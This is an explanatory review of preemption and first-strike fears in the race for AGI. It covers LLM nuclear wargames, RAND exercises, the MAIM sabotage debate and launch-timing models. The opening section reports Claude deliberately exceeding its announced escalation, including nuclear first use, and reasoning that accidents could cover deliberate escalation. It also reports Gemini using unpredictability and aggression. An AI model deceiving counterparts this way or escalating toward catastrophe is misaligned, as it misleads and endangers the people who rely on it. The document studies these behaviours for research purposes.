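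In the other scenarios, the reasoning that Payne quotes is mostly about looking weak, losing ground or missing an opportunity. Gemini's forecasts also suggest fear, since it tended to expect more aggression from its rivals than they showed. Payne thinks this may explain some of Gemini's own aggression. GPT-5.2 tended to expect less aggression than its rivals showed. Overconfidence could be dangerous too. Gemini twice noted GPT-5.2's record of making threats and not carrying them out, predicted that it would stop short again, and lost the game to a nuclear attack that same turn.

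Claude's announcements were less reliable when the stakes were higher. When it took low-level actions, it did what it had announced 84% of the time. When it took actions in the middle of the escalation ladder, which included the first use of nuclear weapons, it went further than it had announced 70% of the time. A rival that had learned to trust Claude early in a crisis would have been badly misled later.

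Accidents made intentions even harder to read. When a model's action escalated by accident, the model had that information, but its rival saw only the action. Claude sometimes reasoned that an accident could provide cover for deliberate escalation, because its rival would assume both were planned. Schelling's householder, by contrast, would want to explain at once that his gun had gone off by mistake.

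These results build on earlier work that Payne summarises. In a 2025 study, Payne and Alloui-Cros collected nearly 32,000 decisions by language models in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Google's model exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models stayed cooperative even when this greatly lowered their scores. Two 2024 studies tested older models. Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simple conflict scenarios, and Lamparth and colleagues found models more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis.

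### People playing out a race for AGI

RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces Breakwater, a game in which people make decisions for the United States and China as the two countries compete to develop AGI. RAND wants to learn when a competitor would use cyberattacks or military force to slow its rival down, how beliefs about the pace of AI development affect the risks it will take, and what makes the competition more or less stable. RAND mainly has preventive attacks in mind, in which a player tries to secure a lead or keep the other side from reaching AGI first. It published the design in April 2026 and describes its findings from the first plays as initial observations and hypotheses.

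Earlier RAND exercises suggest how people reason in this setting. In 2025, six groups of RAND analysts, outside experts and some former senior officials played the president's top national security advisers in a scenario called Cyber Surprise. They learned that a Chinese AI system was rapidly repairing weaknesses in China's networks, shutting American intelligence out of systems it had long been able to enter. Cyberattacks then hit American industry and banking, and the evidence pointed to China but did not prove it was responsible.

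In the wargame described in the newsletter article *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, many participants wanted to sabotage the Chinese system or use their remaining access before it disappeared. Several spoke of having to "use it or lose it". They did not know how capable the system was, how far comparable American systems had come, or whether the Chinese government controlled the attacks. Doubt about readiness made them more willing to act, whereas it had helped to restrain Kennedy in 1962. One difference is that Kennedy could wait and still strike later, but these players thought they would lose the option if they waited.

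Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report on another set of exercises in *Infinite Potential*. Participants who thought AGI would give a lasting edge to whoever got it first, a belief similar to expecting a first-strike advantage, recommended more aggressive responses, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. Participants' advice also depended on how much time they thought they had, which in turn depended on what they meant by AGI. People given the same facts could therefore disagree about whether to act because they were picturing different technologies.

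### Small stakes and assigned roles

Attacking is far less risky in the laboratory games than it is for a state. A player who presses the red button gives up 100 of 1,500 points and is then safe. A government that starts a war might lose cities, allies or power, and it could seldom be sure of disarming its enemy. The critical probability of 18% depends on the payoffs that the experimenters chose, so a high rate of attack in the game does not predict how often governments would strike. Players also had no allies and no intermediate option such as Kennedy's blockade.

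The players are often students. Gries, in *How Defensive Aggression Contributes to Great Power Conflict*, at least included different countries by having 320 students from the United States, China and Japan play the button game against one another. But a student decides alone and has no career or country at stake, while governments decide in groups. Mifune, Hizen and colleagues (2016), in *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict*, note that belonging to a group made people greedier in previous research. If that holds for cabinets, an experiment on individuals could measure the effect of fear accurately but understate how much greed leads states to attack.

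The language models had nothing at stake, and their instructions described one leader as cautious and the other as unpredictable, dramatic and willing to take risks. When Gemini described its unpredictability as a tool, it was partly repeating those instructions. Payne replies that every model played both leaders and kept its own style in either role, so the instructions are unlikely to explain all the differences between the models. They could still explain much of what the models had in common, including their readiness to use nuclear weapons. The models were also trained on decades of writing about nuclear strategy, in which limited nuclear strikes are a familiar subject.

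Twenty-one games are too few to measure rare events such as a deliberate all-out attack, and newer models have replaced all three that Payne tested. A cheap next step would be to have current models play the red-button game thousands of times, varying the cost of pressing the button and whether the opponent has one too. That would show whether their attacks follow the critical probability, and whether they stop attacking when the opponent cannot attack them.

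## Would a state attack a rival's AI programme?

Many players in RAND's Cyber Surprise exercise wanted to sabotage a Chinese AI system without knowing how capable it was. A real government could do the same if it believed that AGI would give the first country to build it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on every rival. If a rival might be close to building AGI and outsiders couldn't see how close, the government could conclude that attacking now is safer than waiting for proof that may come too late.

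This is an argument for prevention, because it does not assume that the rival is about to attack. But it can give the rival a motive for pre-emption. A government that expects an attack on its AI laboratories has a reason to disable the attacker first, or to finish its AI before the attack comes.

A government can doubt any of these steps, and small doubts add up. Suppose it sees a 70% chance that AGI would bring a decisive advantage, a 70% chance that its rival is close and a 70% chance that the rival would use AGI to dominate it. If the three are independent, the chance that all are true is only 34%. The table compares this government with one that is certain of all three. Being dominated counts as a loss of 100 for either government, and all the numbers are invented.

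| | Chance of stopping the rival | Cost of attacking | Net value if the danger is 34% likely | Net value if the danger is certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | 10% | 2 | 1.4 | 8 |
| Missile strike | 50% | 30 | −13 | 20 |

The doubtful government should try sabotage but not missiles, while the certain one should fire missiles, even though they would work no better and be just as dangerous for it as for the doubtful government.

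### Would AGI make a country unbeatable?

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) suggest that the prospect of a rival gaining superintelligence might lead a state to attack the rival's AI programme. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt is a former head of Google and Wang founded the AI data company Scale AI. They wrote that a country with sole possession of superintelligence might be as overwhelming "as the Conquistadors were to the Aztecs". One fear is that such a country could end nuclear deterrence by finding an enemy's missile submarines and mobile launchers, or by building a missile defence that nothing could get through.

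Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* explains how a small lead in AI could grow much larger. Once AI can do AI research, each generation of systems helps to build a better one, and the first country to reach that point may pull away from the rest. It could then interfere with its rivals' AI programmes while turning its lead into economic, industrial and finally military dominance.

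In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon disputes the last step. He uses "AGI" for everything from today's systems to superintelligence, so he means his argument to cover even the most powerful AI. He argues that nuclear weapons changed war by letting a country destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. A country that AGI had made immensely rich would still find any nuclear-armed rival very hard to invade.

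AGI could remove that obstacle only if it made possible either a strike that destroyed all of the rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. A disarming strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads, and destroy them all at about the same time. If the attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each of 200 weapons, it has only a 13% chance of destroying them all. At 99.9% per weapon, that chance rises to 82%, which still leaves almost a one in five chance of retaliation. Fearon adds that the attacker could not reliably estimate its chances, because nobody can rehearse such a strike and a better computer cannot make up for the missing test data.

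A state might not need to find every one of its rival's weapons if it launched a cyberattack on the rival's command system. But Fearon thinks the damage would be temporary, so the attacker would still have to follow up with missiles or overthrow the government. The rival could also protect itself by disconnecting its systems from outside networks. To get past missile defences, a rival could add decoys and missiles that change course unpredictably, or smuggle small bombs into the attacker's country much as criminals smuggle drugs. Russia's worries about American missile defences already seem to have contributed to its work on Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo.

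In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. They suggest that people guessing whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. Their argument is a reason to be less sure of Fearon's conclusion, but not evidence for the opposite one. Fearon also points out that, by this reasoning, AGI might do anything that the laws of physics allow, so people could not trust even their own government with it, and the rational course would be to destroy all work on it everywhere.

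His case is strongest against the possibility of conquering a nuclear power, but it doesn't rule out smaller gains. He accepts that AGI might help a country seize marginal territory, and that better targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. A country that could fix every weakness in its own networks while disabling its enemy's networks might also gain a great deal for a time. In Levy's account, the prospect of ever larger concessions can be enough to motivate preventive war, so a state might attack to prevent an advantage well short of domination.

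Even a smaller advantage would take time to acquire. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, points out that a country with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and power, which might sometimes be unworkable. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects superintelligence to arrive through a thousand small steps, sooner in some fields than in others. If he is right, there will be no single moment at which one country becomes able to dominate the rest.

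### What leaders would have to believe

A government may attack even if Fearon is right about AGI. In another chapter of the same collection, the RAND political scientist Karl Mueller argues that stability depends less on how quickly AGI arrives, or on what it can do, than on what leaders expect. A government that wrongly thinks its nuclear forces will soon be useless has the same motive to attack as one that is right. Fearon thinks a planned nuclear first strike is unlikely. He worries more about two sides frightening each other in an intense crisis, when even a small improvement in a first strike's odds of success could matter.

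Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, study which beliefs make an attack more likely. Their framework has four variables, which Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter on AI research, quotes from a later version of their paper:

- how leaders expect the balance of power to shift
- how well different kinds of preventive action would work
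- what each kind would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, including a conflict in which a stronger rival makes excessive demands

A state is more likely to attack a rival's AI programme if its leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages. An attack is more likely still if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first country's lead to last. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armies, a country that is behind has time to catch up and less reason to attack.

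Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They also think that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one, and they kept this conclusion in the revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. A country that already has AGI knows that AGI is possible and has some idea of its power, while a country that is behind has more to fear but has to act on a forecast. The country with AGI may also have new weapons to attack with. If the countries behind it foresee this, they have another reason to act before it develops AGI.

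Few leaders now seem to hold all of the most dangerous beliefs. According to Mazarr, most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but that China's AI community is less focused on it than Silicon Valley is. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the Americans build AGI first, expecting to copy it and use it better. In that case, an attack would destroy the work that China hoped to steal. Rendall and colleagues think that many policymakers will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes preventive war less likely but also leads them to underestimate the danger of losing control of AI.

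Beliefs like these can change quickly. Delaney points out that nuclear deterrence through mutual destruction would have sounded absurd in the 1930s. Rendall and colleagues think that states might risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Cuba in 1962, if they could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. Clark sees a dilemma for anyone who advises governments, because leaders need to know how powerful AI may become, but those who take this most seriously may also be the most willing to attack.

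### When nobody can see who is ahead

Governments can count aircraft and missiles, but they have no comparable way to measure AI. Rendall and colleagues describe existing measures of what AI systems can do as imprecise and often wrong, so two governments could look at the same systems and disagree about who is stronger. One might also enter a confrontation unaware that its rival had already broken into its networks. Both governments could then go to war, each believing it had a good chance of winning.

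Delaney is more optimistic about what a rival could find out. He expects China to watch American AI closely and doubts that American companies' security can keep Chinese spies out. But knowing what a system can do today is much easier than predicting what its successors will make possible. More of China's influential figures doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence, so they might have good information about an American project and still fail to see its importance.

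Poor information can make an attack more attractive, because waiting is unsafe for a government that cannot watch its rival. In the table's missile strike example, if a government thinks the danger is 80% likely, striking now has a net value of 10. If it will get no warning, waiting is worth nothing, so it strikes. If it instead has an 80% chance of detecting a real danger in time and will never strike by mistake, it can wait and strike later. A later strike against a real danger has a net value of 20, so waiting is worth 80% × 80% × 20 = 12.8, and the government waits. It will still attack 64% of the time, but only when the danger is real.

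Poor information can also discourage an attack. If the same government did not know where its rival's most important computers were, its chance of success might fall from 50% to 35%, which would give striking now a net value of −2. In another chapter of the collection, Vaynman and Volpe expect that any lead in AI will be short, and that it will be unclear how large the lead is or how long it will last. They think this will make states less inclined to take dramatic action.

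A secretive AI programme, like a hidden weapons programme, can create both pressure to attack and reasons for restraint. Kreps thinks a long period of ambiguity before AGI would be more dangerous than AGI itself. If so, better information would be valuable even if it were sometimes bad news.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope to use the threat of attack to create stability. Under their proposal, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), if one state made an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project. Because every state expects this, none should try. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed in return. Hendrycks and his co-authors think something like MAIM already exists and that governments should make it more stable.

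A state can respond to a rival's AI programme in escalating steps. It begins with espionage, to learn what the rival is doing and what to target. It can then covertly sabotage the programme, for example by degrading a training run, the long computation that produces an AI model. If that fails, it can launch open cyberattacks on a data centre or its power supply. Physical attacks on data centres are a last resort within the contest over AI, though a desperate state might then widen the conflict by threatening other targets.

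A rival's good intentions would not be enough to prevent these attacks. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a superintelligence would threaten other states whether or not its makers kept control of it, because the makers could use it to dominate and an uncontrolled AI could itself become the danger. A promise not to dominate anyone addresses only the first fear. A government would have to prove that its AI was safe, or slow down, to remove the second.

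MAIM could therefore slow every country's progress, which is part of its appeal to people who think a race is dangerous. But it works only if rivals can see a bid for dominance early enough to stop it. Three RAND analysts, Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, doubted that rivals could. Mazarr later restated their objections.

Their first concern was that no obvious threshold separates ordinary AI research from a bid for dominance. Intelligence about a rival's progress would also rarely be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Delaney adds that a country could expand its data centres and training runs gradually, so that no single step seemed to call for an attack.

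Delaney also offers counter-arguments to these objections, some his own and some from Hendrycks and Adam Khoja's reply to their critics. One is that a threat can deter without specifying exactly what would trigger it. Russia does not know exactly what its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot one down, but it is more cautious than it would be if NATO never fired. Another is that a state can reveal its limits by starting with milder actions. A small act of sabotage would warn the rival that worse might follow and leave time to negotiate.

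These replies are more convincing about slow competition than about a sudden breakthrough. Escalating step by step takes time, and covert sabotage is a poor warning if the victim mistakes it for a technical fault. Delaney accepts that MAIM depends on the speed of progress, because rivals will notice too late if it is too fast and nobody will gain a decisive lead if it is too slow. He thinks a transition lasting months or years would probably give China time to notice and respond.

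The RAND analysts also thought the threat of physical attack was not credible. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. The counter-argument is that the computers needed for advanced AI are still concentrated in few places, and that moving them underground or spreading them out would take long enough for a rival to catch up. The two sides may partly disagree because they have different goals in mind, since an attacker might delay one project by hitting a few sites but would need to hit many more to cripple a country's whole AI industry. Delaney also mentions that nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere could wreck electronics across the United States, which supports Mazarr's point that a thorough attack might have to be nuclear.

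Another objection is that the threat of attack revives the fear Schelling described. A country that finished its superintelligence before the attack came could use it to prevent the attack, so the threat would give the country a reason to rush and to hide its work. Its rival, knowing this, would have a reason to attack sooner and on weaker evidence. Mazarr and his colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", and in Root's games the possibility of pre-emptive strikes also made the competition less stable.

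Mazarr thinks the comparison with the Cold War is misleading for a related reason. Nuclear deterrence was stable because each side had a secure second strike, so neither gained by rushing to attack. Under MAIM, each side threatens to strike first if the other gets too far ahead. That threat is easier to carry out if AI projects are vulnerable, whereas Cold War deterrence depended on protecting the weapons each side would use to retaliate.

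A government that wanted MAIM to work might therefore have to leave its own AI projects open to attack. Delaney lists two ways to do this. The government could build data centres far from cities and military bases, so that sabotage would kill fewer people, and it could choose not to adopt the strongest cybersecurity, so that rivals could see inside. Both measures would be hard to impose in the United States, where private companies own most of the industry and have many sites.

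MAIM could also become more dangerous as defences improve. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), point out that AI may make networks and data centres much harder to sabotage. If cyberattacks and covert sabotage stopped working, a government would have to choose between tolerating its rival's project and threatening it with missiles.

Delaney treats the prediction that MAIM will restrain the United States as three claims and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones are true.

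| Claim | Delaney's odds | One reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | 70% | Its nuclear weapons might still protect it |
| China then attacks and delays American AI by at least six months | 60% | It might fear retaliation and a wider war |
| The United States backs down | 60% | It might continue in protected or scattered data centres |

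Multiplying the odds gives about a 25% chance that all three are true. The same figures imply a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down, the outcome that should most worry supporters of MAIM. These odds are one researcher's judgements, and the calculation assumes the claims are largely independent, although China would be less likely to attack if it expected the United States to fight back. The estimates are consistent with Burdette and Demelash's view that war is unlikely, because Delaney counts cyberattacks and covert sabotage as attacks, as well as open war.

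### Strikes and plans so far

In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its war with the United States. The attacks show that data centres are now military targets and that a state with missiles or drones can hit them. But the attacks are poor evidence that fear of AI leads to war, because Iran was already fighting and was retaliating against countries that hosted American bases, so it had ordinary reasons to hit a large American company's property. Mueller had noted in 2025 that AI sites could come under attack in wars with other causes.

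Iran's targets were also in countries without nuclear weapons. An attack on a data centre in the United States or China would be far more dangerous, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country starting a war over activity that looks harmless from outside. They think war is more likely to start over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. An AI race would raise the stakes in a dispute that could already lead to war.

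American analysts have begun to discuss what their government should do if China gets ahead. In the August 2026 CNAS report, Jacob Stokes recommends running an exercise on when and how American officials might intervene to keep China from building AGI. He also recommends preparing to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first. The published list of recommendations does not include military strikes.

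Press coverage put more emphasis on force. One news account said Stokes had written that the United States should consider striking the data centres that train and run China's AGI if China made a surprise breakthrough, possibly before the AGI was complete. The two descriptions are compatible, because officials who rehearse an intervention will have to consider strikes. But recommending that officials study when an attack might make sense is much weaker than recommending an attack, and a Chinese official who read only the news account might miss the difference.

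CNAS divides the competition into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to build it, only one has it, or both have it. Policymakers may not know which phase they are in, because AGI may not arrive at a definite or visible moment. CNAS therefore also recommends better tracking of what goes into building AGI and what the most advanced systems can do. An exercise that gave players this information would leave out the hardest part of the real decision.

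### Three ways to discourage an attack

Mueller groups the ways to prevent an attack on an AI programme by how they change the attacker's calculation. A government can make the attack less likely to succeed, make it cost more, or make leaving the programme alone more attractive. With the invented numbers used above, a missile strike has a net value of 10 to a government that thinks the danger is 80% likely. Any one of these changes would make it unattractive:

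| Mueller's approach | Example of a change | New net value of the strike |
|---|---|---|
| Protect and preempt | Chance of success falls from 50% to 35% | −2 |
| Threaten and respond | Cost of attacking rises from 30 to 45 | −5 |
| Reassure and reward | Likelihood of the danger falls from 80% to 55% | −2.5 |

Protection includes hiding sites, hardening them, defending them and keeping spare capacity, perhaps in allied countries. Burdette and Demelash also favour spreading AI development across several protected data centres. But a government has to pay for protection in advance, and an attacker can look for whatever is still exposed. Protection also does little against attacks that are nearly free. In the example, covert sabotage costs only 2, so defenders would have to cut its chance of success from 10% to below 2.5% before it stopped being worth trying.

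Mueller's first approach also includes striking the rival's weapons before the rival can use them. Such a strike might protect an AI programme, but it would look like preparation for war and could start a war between the United States and China.

Threats of retaliation are more convincing against large attacks than small ones. A missile strike on American data centres would reveal who launched it and could lead to nuclear war, while a covert cyberattack might do neither. Threatening to damage the attacker's own AI programme in return may not be enough to deter an attack, because a country that is losing the race might gladly accept damage to both programmes. Retaliation also requires knowing who attacked, so Mueller values the ability to trace covert attacks.

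Reassurance matters because a government can attack even when it expects to do badly, if it thinks peace will be worse. Mueller's example is Japan in 1941. To reassure each other, the United States and China might share some AI technology or let each other see more of their work. Their leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, according to CNAS. But reputations change slowly, and a country that grows much stronger may abandon its promises. Delaney suggests that the United States could adopt rules forbidding its own AI to help overthrow foreign governments, though he doubts that American leaders would accept such a limit.

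These approaches can work against each other. A government cannot make its data centres both safe from attack and reassuringly vulnerable, and technology it shares to calm a rival may make the rival better at attacking. Spare capacity causes fewer such problems, because it protects a programme without threatening anyone. Mazarr includes it in a strategy of restraint and resilience, proposed as an alternative to MAIM. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also includes it in a plan for surviving the transition to AGI without trying to win it.

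Because the danger depends on what foreign leaders believe, Mueller also advises a leading country not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its military power. But the American government can control only some of what those leaders hear. AI companies are louder, and they attract investment by telling the world that AGI will change everything.

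## Do AI developers release early because they cannot see how close rivals are?

For an AI company, the nearest thing to a first strike is usually launching a product before a rival does, which may win customers, investors and researchers. The first-strike advantage is usually smaller for companies than for states, because a launch doesn't disarm the rival, which can still release its own product a week later. It would be large only if the first system to reach some level, such as AGI, left almost nothing for the second to gain.

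Economists study these choices with timing games, in which players decide when to act rather than whether to.

### How fear of being second brings a launch forward

*Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) studies two firms that can each adopt a new technology. Adoption gets cheaper over time, but the first firm to adopt earns extra profit until the other follows. Each firm can see what the other has done and respond at once.

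In an invented example, the value of going first rises by 10 for each month of waiting, up to month 12, and the value of going second rises by 5.

| Month of first launch | Value to the first firm | Value to the second firm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 30 |
| 4 | 40 | 40 |
| 8 | 80 | 60 |
| 12 | 120 | 80 |

Both firms would like to launch first in month 12. But if one plans to do so, the other can launch slightly earlier and get almost 120 instead of 80. The first firm can foresee this and plan an even earlier launch, and so on. The undercutting stops at month 4, when leading is worth no more than following. One firm launches then and both get 40, half of what the second firm would get if the first launched in month 12.

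Both firms in this example hurry because each knows that the other is ready.

Fudenberg and Tirole also found that both firms can wait and adopt late together if going first brings only a small gain. Joint late adoption is more likely when the second firm would follow quickly, so it may describe chatbots better than AGI. Tsay showed in *Preemption and rent equalization in the adoption of new technology* (2012) that their assumptions do not guarantee an early-adoption equilibrium.

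People in experiments seldom act as early as theory predicts. In a related game, two players take turns choosing whether to end the game by taking the larger share of a growing pot or to let the pot grow. In theory, the first player should take the money immediately. *Reputations in the adoption of a new technology* (Hendricks, 1992) reports that this happened in only 37 of 662 games.

### What changes when progress is private

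Hendricks shows that a small doubt about whether a rival is able to launch first can make both firms wait. In his model, some firms are innovators, which can launch at any time, and others are imitators, which can only copy. Each firm knows only its own type. An innovator that waits looks like an imitator, and a firm that thinks it faces an imitator has less reason to hurry.

With the payoffs in the table, the earliest possible launch under Hendricks's formula is month 4 + 8√q, where q is the chance that a rival is an imitator. If q is 1%, nobody launches before about month 4.8. If q is 25%, nobody launches before month 8, and an innovator's expected payoff is 80, twice what it was when both firms were known to be ready.

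A rival that is not ready now may become ready later. *Potential Competition in Preemption Games* (Bobtcheff and Mariotti, 2010) models firms that each become able to launch at a random time known only to themselves. If firms rarely become ready, one that does will wait almost as long as if it had no competitor. Fudenberg and Tirole's result holds again if firms become ready very quickly. A firm's fear of being beaten also depends on the date, because a rival that was probably unready in January may well be ready by June. Suppose waiting another month would raise the value of a launch by 5%, but an unready rival has a 10% chance of becoming ready in that month. If later months would offer no better trade-off, the firm should launch as soon as it can.

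*Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) models a situation closer to that of an AI laboratory. Each firm's product improves in random steps that its rival cannot see, and each firm must decide when to stop improving its product and file a patent. In equilibrium, a firm files once its product passes a standard that falls over time, because the rival has probably been improving too. A firm might therefore release a product in month 12 that it would have kept working on in month 3.

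But when both firms can see each other's progress, the standard immediately drops to its lowest level. Hopenhayn and Squintani find that firms wait longer on average when progress is private. In these models, firms launch earlier because they fear being second, but they usually launch later if they can't see a rival's progress.

That conclusion depends on firms having realistic expectations. The players don't know how far their rival has got, but they know how likely each possibility is. A real firm might think its rival is a month from launching when the rival is actually a year away, and launch too early as a result. It could not make that mistake if it could see the rival's work.

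### Why a shared catastrophe may not deter a launch

The product in these games is harmless, but *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two players racing to deploy an AGI that might cause a catastrophe for both. V is the value of a safe AGI, π is the probability that it is safe, I is the investment needed to deploy it, and D is each player's loss from a catastrophe. S is the share of the value that goes to whoever comes second.

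Leader's payoff: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower's payoff: SπV − (1 − π)D

The catastrophe term, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, because staying out of the race gives no protection from the winner's mistake. A player that compares leading with following therefore finds that the term cancels, and it deploys when

V > I ÷ ((1 − 2S)π)

Suppose the investment is 10, the chance of safety is 0.5 and second place gets nothing. The deployment threshold is then 20, however bad the catastrophe would be. To break even compared with nobody deploying, the leader needs a much larger prize:

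V > (I + (1 − π)D) ÷ ((1 − S)π)

| | D = 100 | D = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Value at which a player deploys | 20 | 20 |
| Value at which deploying breaks even | 120 | 220 |
| Leader's payoff if V = 60 | −30 | −80 |
| Follower's payoff if V = 60 | −50 | −100 |

At a value of 60, both players expect to lose, but the leader loses 20 less. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". A worse catastrophe widens this range without making anyone more willing to wait.

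Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which π is the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy. A state that waits keeps the peace, which is worth 0. With the same numbers, its threshold for attacking is 120 when D is 100 and 220 when D is 200, so a worse war does deter an attack. The leader's payoff is the same in the standoff as in the AGI race, but waiting avoids the disaster only in the standoff.

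The incentive to deploy early is stronger for players who think they are safer than their rivals. Suppose a firm puts its own chance of safety at 50% and its rival's at 45%. If it holds back, it expects the rival to expose everyone to a greater danger. Its deployment threshold falls from 20 to 10 when D is 100, and to 0 when D is 200, so fear of catastrophe makes it deploy sooner. Tan calls this extra motive the "saviour premium". By the same equation, if the firm put its rival's chance of safety at 60%, its threshold would be 40 when D is 100 and 60 when D is 200.

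Tan proposes two remedies, which are to make firms forfeit a deposit if they deploy an uncertified system and to share the prize. With D at 100, raising the deployment threshold to 220, where the benefits would cover both players' expected losses, would require a deposit of 200 or a share of about 45% for the second player. Tan admits that no one could post enough collateral to cover global ruin, but argues that smaller amounts would still discourage unsafe launches.

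### What if the rival is not ready?

Tan writes that uncertainty about a rival's progress is a main reason for urgency, but the equations don't include that uncertainty. They compare leading with following a rival that deploys immediately and is no safer. If the rival might not deploy, waiting could prevent the catastrophe, so the harm from the catastrophe no longer cancels out of the comparison.

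Suppose a firm can deploy now and be sure of going first. If it waits, there is some chance that its rival deploys. Otherwise nobody does, and the firm gets 0. With Tan's other assumptions unchanged, the deployment thresholds become:

| Chance that the rival deploys if the firm waits | D = 100 | D = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 20 |
| 90% | 30 | 40 |
| 50% | 70 | 120 |
| 0% | 120 | 220 |

The top row is Tan's race, and the bottom row matches his nuclear standoff. Between them, the size of the catastrophe matters again. If AGI is worth 60, the critical probability is 60% when D is 100 and 80% when D is 200, so a worse catastrophe makes a firm more willing to wait.

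The case for waiting is stronger than these figures suggest, because the firm could use the time to make its system safer. In Tan's model, doubling the time spent on safety research would raise the chance that the system is safe from 50% to 75%. If the rival still wasn't ready by then, the firm could deploy with an expected payoff of 10 instead of −30. Including that option raises the critical probability from 60% to 67% when D is 100.

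Delay can help a firm even if its rival is certain to deploy. If the rival would wait until it reached 75% safety, the firm would get −25 by following and −30 by deploying now, so it should let the rival go first.

Tan's suicide region is therefore better understood as a stag hunt. When D is 100 and V is between 20 and 120, a firm should deploy if it is sure its rival will, and wait if it is sure its rival won't. Tan assumes that each firm is sure its rival will deploy. In the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, the two sides choose before either has accelerated, and mutual restraint is possible. Tan argues that his model describes a race already under way, but a rival that is racing to develop AGI may still be years from deploying it.

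### When knowing more about a rival makes firms careless

A firm can also respond to a rival by launching on the same date with less testing. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) examines this choice by adding luck to the 2013 model of Armstrong and colleagues, so that a small lead improves the chance of winning but does not guarantee it.

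How much a lead matters depends on what Emery-Xu and colleagues call decisiveness. A side that is ahead by 0.1 on their scale has a 52% chance of winning when decisiveness is 1, 65% when it is 6 and 95% when it is 30. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting safety slightly then greatly improves the chance of winning.

As in the 2013 model, seeing a rival's capability makes a race safer if the two sides are far apart and more dangerous if they are close. The danger outweighs the benefit only in highly decisive races. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues graph, public information becomes more dangerous than private information when decisiveness rises above about 6.

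If this applies to firms, ordinary chatbots and AGI may need different treatment. A firm whose chatbot comes second can still attract millions of users, so seeing a rival's progress might make the firm more careful. If firms believed that the first AGI would take the whole market, learning that they were nearly tied could be dangerous.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser, as well as the winner, can cause a disaster. This seems realistic for AI, since every developer tests powerful systems. Each side then has less reason to be careful, because its own caution removes only part of the danger. In one version, two bitter rivals each choose a safety level of 44% when both contribute equally to the risk, down from 80% when only the winner can cause a disaster.

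Two historical cases show how mistaken beliefs about a rival can speed up a race. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to catch up. When the United States learned in 1961 that the Soviet Union had only four intercontinental missiles, it had 40 of its own. Albert Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

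These cases are better evidence about speed than about safety. The missile race shows that a country built more weapons because it misjudged its rival, but not that it tested them less carefully. The Manhattan Project is closer to the model. Scientists published important results on nuclear fission when nobody knew whether a bomb was practical, and estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons. As the estimates narrowed, the work became secret and spending rose sharply. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute both changes to rising decisiveness, but the United States also entered the war in December 1941, which would have made the work more urgent regardless.

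### Launches that firms hurried

ChatGPT is the clearest AI example of a launch driven by fear of an unseen rival. OpenAI had planned to release a stronger model, GPT-4, in early 2023. The New York Times reported in February 2023 that executives changed their minds in mid-November 2022 and told staff to quickly release a chatbot based on older technology. Some of them worried that other companies would release chatbots first, according to people the newspaper interviewed. They also wanted feedback that would help improve GPT-4. ChatGPT came out 13 days after staff received the assignment.

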